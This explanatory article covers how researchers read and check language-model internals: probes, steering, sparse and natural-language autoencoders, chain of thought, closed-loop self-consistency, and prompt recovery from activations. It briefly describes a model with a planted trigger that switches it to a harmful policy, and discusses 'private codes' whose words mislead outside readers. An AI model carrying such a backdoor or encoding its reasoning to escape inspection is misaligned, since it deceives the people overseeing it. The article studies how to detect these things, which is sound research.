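# Self-consistency of internal representations in language models and how it can be measured

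## How a language model stores information and how researchers read it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make its prediction, it computes a very large quantity of numbers, which hold whatever the model has extracted from the text so far, such as that the passage is in Spanish or that a bracket is still open. Together, these numbers amount to an internal code that forms during training without anyone designing it, and there is no ready-made key to what the numbers mean.

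A code is self-consistent, roughly, if decoding a stored item and then encoding the result gives the same code again. This is simple to test on a system that has a decoder. A language model has no built-in decoder for its internal states, so researchers have to make one, and they then have reason to doubt the decoder as well as the code. Self-consistency matters in practice because people who inspect models for hidden faults often read these internal states, or the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and both kinds of inspection assume that the code means what it appears to mean.

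### One sentence through a model

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example. Anthropic's model, Claude, continues it with "8".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe as words, word fragments and special characters. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models share this design, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

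$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is that output plus the attention term. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the position of the final "is" can use information from "legs" and "webs". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Each layer adds to the running total instead of replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

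An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. It is the model's internal state at that point. A twelve-token sentence in a sixty-layer model produces 720 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's post, explains that at the first layer the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position, and that at the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token ("8"), adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text, repeating this loop many times to produce a long answer.

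Getting to "8" seems to require "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers looked for it with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A direction in the space of activations is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the thousands of numbers in an activation. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens estimates which direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. The researchers found "spider" partway up the stack of layers. When they replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

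### What it means to encode a fact

The activation contains only numbers, not the word "spider" itself. Saying that these numbers encode a fact makes two claims, either of which can be true without the other: that someone can recover the fact from the numbers, and that something later in the computation depends on it.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the middle level, the state must carry information relevant to the system's goals, in a format that a later process could use. At the strictest level, the state must actually affect what happens downstream.

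The format in which a language model stores information makes it hard for outsiders to read. Similarly, the signals leaving the retina carry enough information to identify the object in view, but a simple readout can't extract it until the rest of the visual system has processed those signals further. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for somebody with the key. The later layers of a language model effectively have the key because they formed in the same training as the code they receive, but a researcher has to reconstruct it from outside.

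A model can also store one fact in several forms that it uses for different tasks. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" pattern for the "French" one. Claude then identified the language as French, and it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked only to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Evidently Claude represented the language in more than one form, and the edit changed only one of them. A claim that a model encodes a fact should therefore specify which task it uses that encoding for.

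Philosophers often also require that a state that represents something be capable of misrepresenting it, a condition that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists alongside information and use. The spider experiment gives an example of misrepresentation. After the swap, the internal state represented an ant although the text still described a spider, and the model's answer was wrong in just the way one would expect from that mistake.

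### Reading with probes

The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. A researcher collects activations from texts where the property is known, such as true and false statements, then trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a learned weight, add up the results, and compare the total with a threshold.

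Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted fault. The model behaved normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt, and then it followed a harmful policy. The experimenters took the difference between the model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. This single direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. None of the examples used to compute the direction contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

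A high score can still come mostly from the probe itself, because a flexible enough classifier can learn the task with little help from the activation. The standard check is to train the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the activation stores the information. Researchers keep probes small partly to reduce this risk.

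The other explanation is that the information is there but idle, left over from some earlier step. To find out, researchers can delete it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, a method known as amnesic probing. If $w$ is the direction that the probe found, they replace the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which is the same activation with everything along $w$ removed. A clear drop in performance suggests that the model was using the information, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. No drop is harder to interpret, because a second copy may have survived, as the Spanish one did. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the main lesson from this line of work: how accurately a probe reads a property need not track how much the property matters to the task. The same dissociation turns up in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability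 Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to experiments on human vision in which the category of an object was decodable across much of the visual system, while only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

A probe's answer can differ from the model's own. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small and old by present standards. When asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model assigned high probability to "yes", while a linear probe on its activations favoured "no". On CREAK, a set of true and false factual assertions, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time when asked directly, which is about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. On a set of general yes-or-no questions, the two accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

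Some earlier researchers had likened such mismatches between probe and model to deception. Liu and colleagues found that most of them arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and that only the CREAK dataset had a substantial number of cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The comparison is also uneven, since the probe gets many labelled examples and the model gets none. When they trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets. Because a probe learns from its own training examples, its answer does not necessarily reflect what the model represents as true.

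### Writing with steering

Steering goes the other way. The experimenter adds a vector to an activation partway through the computation, leaves the model's weights alone, and lets the remaining layers run:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector $v$ is applied. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a common way to get $v$ is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. The same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the outcome also depends on the activations it is added to and on how later layers process the result.

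A related method swaps one pattern for another, as in the spider experiment. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They then suppressed the features they had identified with Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model was using its representation of the state to produce the capital. They also found evidence of a shortcut operating alongside this step. They acknowledge that these examples are success cases, and that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

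Intervention can also show whether a representation affects the model's answer, which reading alone cannot. When Claude silently picks a sport, the lens shows "Soccer" just before the answer. If researchers replace the "Soccer" representation with the one for "Rugby", Claude reports rugby, so the representation does affect the answer.

In a follow-up experiment, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* split the full vector for a concept into two parts. One part was a combination of a few lens patterns and accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the other was the remainder. The researchers scaled both parts to equal strength and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The share of the activation that a pattern accounts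 for is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's output depends on it, at least when the task is to name a concept.

### Autoencoders and training by reward

That result matters for autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce as much of their input as possible. An autoencoder is a pair of maps, an encoder that turns data into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into data. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. A restriction on the code makes the autoencoder useful, since without one the two maps could simply copy the input.

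The version that researchers most often apply to language models is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ converts an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from the few entries that are not. In the standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises codes that are not sparse. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$ will then correspond to something a person can name. The formula does not account for how the language model uses the activation, so an autoencoder could in principle recover nine tenths of the activation while losing the part that the model's answer depends on.

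In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The system has no correct output to imitate, so it may reach a high reward in a way its designers did not anticipate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use reinforcement learning to train an autoencoder whose middle stage is ordinary text, with accurate reconstruction as the reward.

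### The chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three cars are in a car park and two more arrive. The model writes out the starting number, the arrivals and the sum before answering "5".

One pass through a language model's layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains. Two steps, such as going from webs to spider and from spider to eight legs, fit into a single pass. A long calculation doesn't fit, so the model has to write intermediate results as tokens, which are then fed back into the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this text as a working memory and as the only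 route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. The text can omit reasoning that fits inside the passes.

The model therefore takes its own output as input. It uses an activation with thousands of numbers to choose a single token, and the next pass starts from little more than that token's identity. Attention can still retrieve what the model computed at earlier positions, but only for use in layers above the ones that computed it, so the early layers can get the results of later layers only through the text.

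Does a model read its own codes the way it writes them, and could an outsider tell? "Codes" covers both the activations that one layer hands to the next and the text that one pass hands to the next. The two halves of the question need separate evidence. A model might read its own codes correctly even if outsiders can't, just as the owner of an encrypted file can recover contents that a stranger can't read. Conversely, a probe can accurately read a property that the model never uses.

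### An older method with the same name

Readers who search for "self-consistency" will mostly find something else. Wang and colleagues gave the name to a way of getting better answers out of a model: sample several chains of thought for the same question, throw away the reasoning, and keep the final answer that occurs most often. With $m$ samples and answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

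$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Self-consistency relies on correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics problems. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) still describes the method as widely used.

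The vote counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model encodes the problem the same way on each run. A model could answer "18" in all forty runs while encoding the problem differently each time, or it could encode the problem identically and still give different answers because the sampling is random.

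## What it means for an encoding to be self-consistent

The idea of a self-consistent encoding comes from work on images. In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022) proposed self-consistency as one of two principles that they believe govern every intelligent system, natural or artificial. They present it as a position paper and leave most of the proofs to other work.

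Their system is an autoencoder whose encoder $f$ runs twice, first on a piece of data $x$ and then on what the decoder $g$ regenerates from the code $z$:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;f\;} z \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat{x} \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat{z}$$

If $x$ is a photograph of a dog, $z$ might be a short list of numbers that describes the breed, the pose and the lighting. Then $\hat{x}$ is the picture that $g$ generates from this list, and $\hat{z}$ is the list that $f$ computes from that picture. Ma and his co-authors compare $z$ with $\hat{z}$, whereas training for an ordinary autoencoder compares $x$ with $\hat{x}$. The encoding is self-consistent if $f(g(z)) = z$ for every code $z$ that $f$ produces from the data.

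*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that Ma co-wrote, calls a representation consistent if $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, and self-consistent if $\hat{z}$ is close to $z$. Either kind of agreement can hold sample by sample, or only between the two collections as a whole. Below, "outer error" means the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and "inner error" the gap between $z$ and $\hat{z}$.

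### Why compare codes and not data

One reason to compare codes instead of images is that codes are much easier to compare if $f$ gives them a simple shape. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value, even though a person would say the two pictures are the same. Measuring the distance between collections of images is also hard. Real images occupy a very thin part of the space of possible images. For example, Ma and colleagues point out that all the pictures of one rotating pen trace a single curve through a space with millions of dimensions. For collections this thin, several standard measures of distance between probability distributions are undefined or require too much computation.

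The other reason is that an animal can't compare its internal picture with the world directly, because its brain receives only what its eyes have already processed. Ma and colleagues add that a colour-blind person's internal representation of the world is unlikely to depend on matching the exact red, green and blue values of a scene. They conclude that internal comparison is arguably all that a self-contained learner can do.

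The colour-blind person also illustrates a limitation of the internal check. If two colours get the same code, a regenerated scene with the wrong one still passes, and only somebody with fuller colour vision would notice. Someone auditing a language model is better placed than a lone learner, because the auditor has the input text as well as the activations and can check both errors.

### A loop that closes on the wrong data

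Suppose the data are pairs of numbers. The encoder keeps the first coordinate, and the decoder fills in zero for the second:

$$(3,4) \xrightarrow{\;f\;} 3 \xrightarrow{\;g\;} (3,0) \xrightarrow{\;f\;} 3$$

The inner error is 0 and the outer error is 4. The pair $(3,-50)$ would also come back as $(3,0)$, with an inner error of 0 and an outer error of 50. The encoding is stable but loses half of the data, and more round trips don't help because $(3,0)$ always comes back as $(3,0)$.

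Ma and colleagues address this problem with a game between $f$ and $g$. Training adjusts $g$ to reduce the distance between $z$ and $\hat{z}$, and adjusts $f$ to increase it. The encoder therefore also detects any remaining differences between the original and regenerated data. *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* (2021), which introduced the method, compares $f$ to the sensor in a feedback system and $g$ to the controller that corrects the error.

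In the example, $f$ could switch to the second coordinate. Then $(3,4)$ gets the code 4 and $(3,0)$ gets the code 0, which exposes the discrepancy, so $g$ has to change. If the data fill the whole plane, no series of such changes lets $g$ recover every point, because a linear encoder that outputs one number always ignores some direction. But if all the data lie on the line through $(0,0)$ and $(3,4)$, the second coordinate is always four thirds of the first, so $g$ can learn to fill it in, and both errors fall to zero with the original $f$. Whether a closed loop can be trusted depends on how many independent ways the data can vary and how many of them the code can represent.

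### Rate reduction as a distance between codes

The game needs a distance between two sets of codes. Ma and colleagues use rate reduction, which is based on how many bits it takes to store a set. Put $n$ codes, each a list of $d$ numbers, into the columns of a matrix $Z$. Pai, Psenka and colleagues (2022), in *Pursuit of a Discriminative Representation for Multiple Subspaces via Sequential Games*, define the coding rate as

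$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\, Z Z^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is the precision with which one wants to store the codes. With logarithms to base 2, $R$ estimates the average number of bits per code. The determinant grows with the volume that the codes take up, so widely spread codes cost more. The interpretation in bits assumes that the codes follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero.

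The distance between the original codes $Z$ and the regenerated codes $\hat{Z}$ is then

$$\Delta R(Z, \hat{Z}) = R([Z, \hat{Z}]) - \tfrac{1}{2}R(Z) - \tfrac{1}{2}R(\hat{Z})$$

where $[Z, \hat{Z}]$ is the pooled set of $2n$ codes. If both sets fill the same region, pooling them adds no volume and the distance is zero.

With $d = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and two original codes, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the determinant is 3 and the rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3$, or about 0.79 bits. If the regenerated codes are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, their rate is also about 0.79 bits, but the pooled set spreads along both axes and has a rate of 1 bit, so the distance is about 0.21 bits. If the regenerated codes equal the originals, the pooled rate stays at about 0.79 bits and the distance is 0.

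The $n$ in the formula is easy to overlook. Ma and colleagues write a constant $\alpha$ in place of $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ and don't specify how it scales. If $\alpha$ is 1 for both the single set and the pooled set, the pooled determinant in the last case rises to 5, and the formula gives a distance of 0.37 bits between a set of codes and itself. Dividing by $n$, the number of samples, removes this error.

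### The right collection with every sample wrong

Suppose two samples have the codes 1 and −1, and a faulty decoder causes the codes to come back swapped after the round trip. The collection of codes is $\{1, -1\}$ both before and after, so any measure that compares only the two collections gives a distance of zero, even though each sample's code is off by 2.

Rate reduction can miss even more than this. Pai and colleagues explain that $\Delta R(Z,\hat{Z})$ is zero exactly when $ZZ^\top = \hat{Z}\hat{Z}^\top$, so it compares only the sums of squares and products of the coordinates. The codes $-1, -1, 2$ and $1, 1, -2$ are different collections, but both average zero and have squares that add up to 6, so the distance between them is zero. Pai and colleagues acknowledge that rate reduction is therefore not a true distance.

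Buchanan and colleagues say that the version of the method without class labels does not guarantee that any single sample comes back close to where it started. They therefore require the rate reduction between each sample's code and its regenerated code to be zero. As written, the swapped samples still meet this requirement, because 1 and −1 have the same square. They also mention that an ordinary distance or a cosine distance can replace rate reduction here, and either would detect the swap. A claim that individual items survive a round trip therefore requires measuring an ordinary distance for each item rather than comparing distributions.

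### When agreement of codes implies agreement of data

Inner agreement guarantees outer agreement if $f$ is one-to-one on the original and regenerated data taken together, so that an original and a different regenerated item never get the same code. Being one-to-one on the original data alone is not enough. For example, the first coordinate identifies every point on the line through $(3,4)$, but a decoder that sets the second coordinate to zero produces points off the line, and the inner check still passes. Buchanan and colleagues warn that many decoders satisfy $f(g(z)) = z$ but fail to return the data to where they came from, especially when the data occupy a thin part of a large space.

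According to the textbook, agreement of codes implies agreement of data under rather mild conditions, such as the data being sufficiently low-dimensional. Ma and colleagues support this with a dimension count. Suppose the data fill a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions and $g$ is linear. The regenerated data then fill at most $k$ dimensions, and the two sets together fill at most $2k$. If a code has more than $2k$ numbers, some encoder can give all of these points distinct codes. Data with 10 dimensions would need codes of at least 21 numbers. The argument shows that a suitable encoder exists, but not that training will find it.

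The textbook's formal result is a theorem by Pai and colleagues for linear encoders and decoders. It assumes two or more classes of data, each with samples that lie on and span their own linear subspace. These subspaces must be linearly independent, the sum of their dimensions must not exceed the dimension of the data space or the code space, and $\varepsilon$ must be small enough. The encoder and decoder play a game in which the encoder moves first and the decoder gives its best response. At every equilibrium, the encoder is one-to-one on each class, the codes of different classes lie at right angles, and the codes of each class span the same subspace before and after being decoded and re-encoded.

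This conclusion is about codes, and it is weaker than agreement of data. Suppose one class lies on the first axis of a three-dimensional space and another on the second axis, with every sample at distance 1 from the origin. The encoder keeps the first two coordinates, and the decoder fills in their sum as the third:

$$(1,0,0) \xrightarrow{\;f\;} (1,0) \xrightarrow{\;g\;} (1,0,1) \xrightarrow{\;f\;} (1,0)$$

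This pair meets the theorem's conditions and is an equilibrium. All the codes agree exactly, even though every regenerated point is wrong. The game doesn't prevent this, as the proof shows, because the decoder moves second and can always bring the distance between codes to zero. The encoder therefore gains nothing by searching for discrepancies, and its best move depends only on how well it separates the classes.

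In experiments on images, the regenerated data often do resemble the originals. Pai and colleagues first tested the linear method on 1,500 artificial points from subspaces of three, four and five dimensions, and the codes behaved as the theorem predicts. On handwritten digits, which don't lie on flat subspaces, the method succeeded only partly. With deeper, nonlinear networks, Buchanan and colleagues show regenerated digits that are almost identical to the originals, and regenerated photographs that keep the pose, shape and layout. So the method can work in cases that the theorem doesn't cover, but a researcher who needs to know whether the regenerated data match the originals has to compare them directly.

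### Why the principle needs parsimony

A much easier way to get a perfect score is to let $f(x) = x$ and $g(z) = z$. Both errors are then zero for every input, but the system has learned nothing about the data. Ma and colleagues make this point when they write that "Having a photographic memory is not intelligence". Any other one-to-one map also gets a perfect score if its exact inverse is the decoder.

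They therefore pair self-consistency with a second principle, parsimony, which requires the code to be as compact and well organised as possible. For data in $k$ classes, with $Z_j$ as the codes of class $j$, they measure parsimony with another form of rate reduction:

$$\Delta R(Z) = R(Z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R(Z_j)$$

This measure is large when the codes as a whole are spread out but each class takes up little room. The identity map generally scores low on it because it leaves the classes as tangled as they were in the data.

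Parsimony on its own fails in the opposite direction. A network that learns only to classify can end up giving every picture of a dog the same final code. That is extremely compact, but no decoder can recover which dog it was. Ma and colleagues accordingly combine both principles in one objective:

$$\max_f \min_g \; \Delta R(Z) + \Delta R(\hat{Z}) + \Delta R(Z, \hat{Z})$$

The first term rewards an encoder that separates the classes, the second rewards a decoder whose output needs few bits to encode, and the third is the distance between the original and regenerated codes.

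### Five concepts and 120 codes

Even together, the two principles don't determine which code word stands for which concept. Suppose a system has five concepts (dog, cat, horse, cow and sheep) and uses the five English words as its code. The encoder could write "cat" for a dog, "horse" for a cat, "cow" for a horse, "sheep" for a cow and "dog" for a sheep, as long as the decoder reversed these substitutions. The decoder would then turn "cat" back into a dog.

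In symbols, if $\pi$ is any reshuffling of the code words, replace the encoder with $f' = \pi \circ f$ and the decoder with $g' = g \circ \pi^{-1}$, where $\circ$ means that one map follows the other. Then

$$g' \circ f' = g \circ \pi^{-1} \circ \pi \circ f = g \circ f$$

and the regenerated data are exactly what they were before. The inner check gives the same verdict too, because $f'(g'(\pi(z))) = \pi(z)$ whenever $f(g(z)) = z$. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ ways to assign five words to five concepts, and all of them get the same round-trip score. Only one matches the dictionary. In 44 of them, not a single concept has its own word.

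Parsimony gives no reason to prefer the original code to the reshuffled one, because both are equally compact. The same holds for numerical codes. One can rotate every code in the same way and rotate it back before decoding without changing the determinant in the coding rate.

A relabelled code loses no information, unlike the encoder that drops a coordinate, and every item comes back correctly, unlike the swapped samples. The code works for its owner, but somebody else who reads "cat" will wrongly take it to mean a cat. A private code is wording that a paired reader decodes correctly although its ordinary meaning is false or absent. To detect one, a researcher needs something from outside the loop, such as an independent reader, meaning a person or model that was not trained with the writer.

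### Three loops for a language model

In a language model, the layers up to a given point turn a text into activations, so they can serve as $f$, but researchers have to supply $g$ themselves. They can build three loops, depending on what they treat as the data and what as the code.

| Loop | What encodes | What decodes | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to activation to text | The model's own layers | A search procedure or a trained inverter | Original text with recovered text |
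| Activation to text to activation | A verbalizer, which describes the activation in words | A reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the words | Original activation with rebuilt activation |
| Text to text to text | A model that writes a summary or its reasoning | A model that works only from what the first one wrote | Original text with regenerated text, or first summary with second |

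In the loop from text to activation to text, the activation is the code. The loop succeeds if the activation identifies the wording of the input, which proofs about transformers suggest is usually possible in principle. Researchers can also do the inner check by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the activations. If the recovered text has "sofa" where the original had "couch", and the two activations are almost the same, the outer check shows an error and the inner check shows hardly any. The outer check is the right one for deciding whether the activation preserves the exact word, while the inner check shows how much the difference affects the model's encoding.

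When the loop runs from activation to text and back, the activation is the data and the text is the code. The verbalizer and the reconstructor together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), like those Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. Comparing the original activation with the rebuilt one measures the outer error, so a good reconstruction score is not yet evidence of self-consistency in Ma's sense. Testing for that would mean giving the rebuilt activation to the verbalizer and checking whether the second description agrees with the first. The relabelling problem is especially serious here because the code consists of English words, which people will read with their ordinary meanings.

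The loop from text to text to text needs no access to activations. For example, a model could summarise a medical case report, a fresh copy of the model could write a full report from that summary, and the first copy could summarise the new report. The fresh copy must not see the original report, or it could take missing details from it. Some disagreement between the two summaries is normal, because a model that samples its words at random will also write different summaries of the same report. The loop reveals a problem only if the two summaries disagree more than two summaries of the same report would.

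A decoder can also succeed by guessing information that the code lacks. If the summary omits the dose of a common drug, the second model may fill in the usual dose and be right, just as a decoder that always fills in zero for the second coordinate is right on data where that coordinate happens to be zero. The researcher has to include cases with unusual doses to find out whether the summary contained the dose. A decoder's failure is also ambiguous, because either the code lacked the information or this particular decoder couldn't extract it.

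The rate-reduction distance is harder to apply to language models than the loops are. Ordinary language models are trained to predict text, which doesn't require their codes to lie on tidy subspaces. Ma and colleagues conjecture that a transformer's layers increase rate reduction step by step, but they infer this from a similarity between formulas. Comparing texts or activations item by item requires fewer assumptions than using the rate-reduction distance.

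### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People may mean different things when they call a model's internal code "consistent". We distinguish five properties because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Recoverability, the property a round trip tests most directly, means that someone with the right decoder can get the content back. An encrypted file is recoverable, and so is each of the 120 animal codes.

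Sameness across contexts means that the same content gets the same code wherever it appears. Suppose a model uses the ordinary animal labels when it reads English and the shifted labels when it reads Spanish, with a decoder that takes the language into account. Every round trip succeeds in both languages, but a probe trained on the English activations would misread the Spanish ones. A change in the code over a conversation or over training is called representational drift. Self-consistency can help limit drift if the old codes stay fixed. Ma and colleagues keep codes from earlier image classes when their system learns a new one, and require the old codes to pass through the loop unchanged. Buchanan and colleagues report that a network trained on two digits at a time could still regenerate 0, 1 and 2 after learning all ten. Without the stored codes, $f$ and $g$ could change together, and round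 trips would still succeed at every stage while the code drifted.

Coherence is about how different codes relate to each other. A model might read "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open" and represent both as true. A probe could then give the two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, even though these should add up to 1. Both sentences might still be fully recoverable, because a round trip tests one item at a time and doesn't compare a statement with its negation. Coherent readings can also be wrong, because if the probe gave 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the two values would leave the sum at 1.

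A model uses a code if its behaviour depends on that code. Swapping Claude's "Spanish" pattern for the "French" one changed some of its answers but not the language it wrote in. A reconstruction score can't show which behaviours depend on a pattern.

A code is legible to outsiders if an independent reader gets the right content from its ordinary meaning. A model could write "cat" for dogs in every context, never contradict itself, and rely on the word whenever it reasons about dogs. Its code would have the other four properties but not legibility. Conversely, a model can write a clear and correct explanation in plain English that has no influence on its answer.

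## Recovering the input from the activations

In the loop from text to activation to text, a researcher tries to recover the input from the activations a model computed while reading it. An early success was with text embeddings, which compress a passage into one list of numbers for use in search. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a system called vec2text that guesses the passage, embeds its guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. Vec2text's best setting recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). For the activations of language models, there is now a proof that the input can be recovered in principle, and an algorithm that recovers it.

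### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove their result for decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights,

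$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all prompts up to a fixed maximum length. A map with this property is called injective, or one-to-one.

The result is surprising because parts of a transformer discard information. For example, layer normalisation subtracts a list's average from each number in it, so it gives the same output for (1, 3) and (2, 4). But there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, and two of them produce the same activations only if the weights happen to have certain exact values.

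To show how rare such weights are, the proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A transformer consists of sums, products, exponentials and similarly smooth operations, so $D$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Suppose a toy model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives one prompt the activation $\theta^2$ and the other $\theta + 2$. The two collide only at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 2$, and a weight drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of equaling either number. Without smoothness, collisions can be common. If the activations were $\max(0,\theta)$ and $\max(0,2\theta)$, they would collide for every negative weight. Nikolaou and colleagues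 checked 18 widely used models and found that all of them use smooth functions in the places where a non-smooth one could cause such collisions.

The remaining step is to show that $D$ is not zero everywhere, which takes only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts have different last tokens, one can switch off the layers so that the final activation depends only on the last token and its position. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to attend almost exclusively to the first position where they differ and copy its content to the last position. Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of weights with no volume. There are finitely many pairs, so the weights that make any pair collide also form a set with no volume.

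The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Each step is a smooth map on the weights. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none, except on a negligible set. Training therefore can't push more than a negligible set of starting weights into a collision. Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

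### The search for collisions

The theorem gives no minimum distance between activations, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured distances in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of about 5 billion pairs. No pair was close enough to meet their collision threshold of 0.000001. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly code snippets that differed only in blank lines at the end.

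In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and they again found no collisions. But experiments can sample only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

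The recovery algorithm, SipIt, works from left to right. Suppose the hidden prompt is "The cat sat". The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until "The" reproduces that activation. It then keeps "The" fixed and tries second tokens until "cat" reproduces the activation at the second position. A prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ takes at most $T|V|$ trials, which is about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. To avoid most of these trials, SipIt uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

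SipIt recovered every token in a test of 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. On Llama-3.1-8B, with weights compressed to 4 bits each, SipIt took about nine minutes for ten-token prompts and again made no errors, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It also tolerates noise as long as the error in each activation is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of two candidate tokens.

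SipIt needs the activations at every position of the prompt. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from a single activation, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

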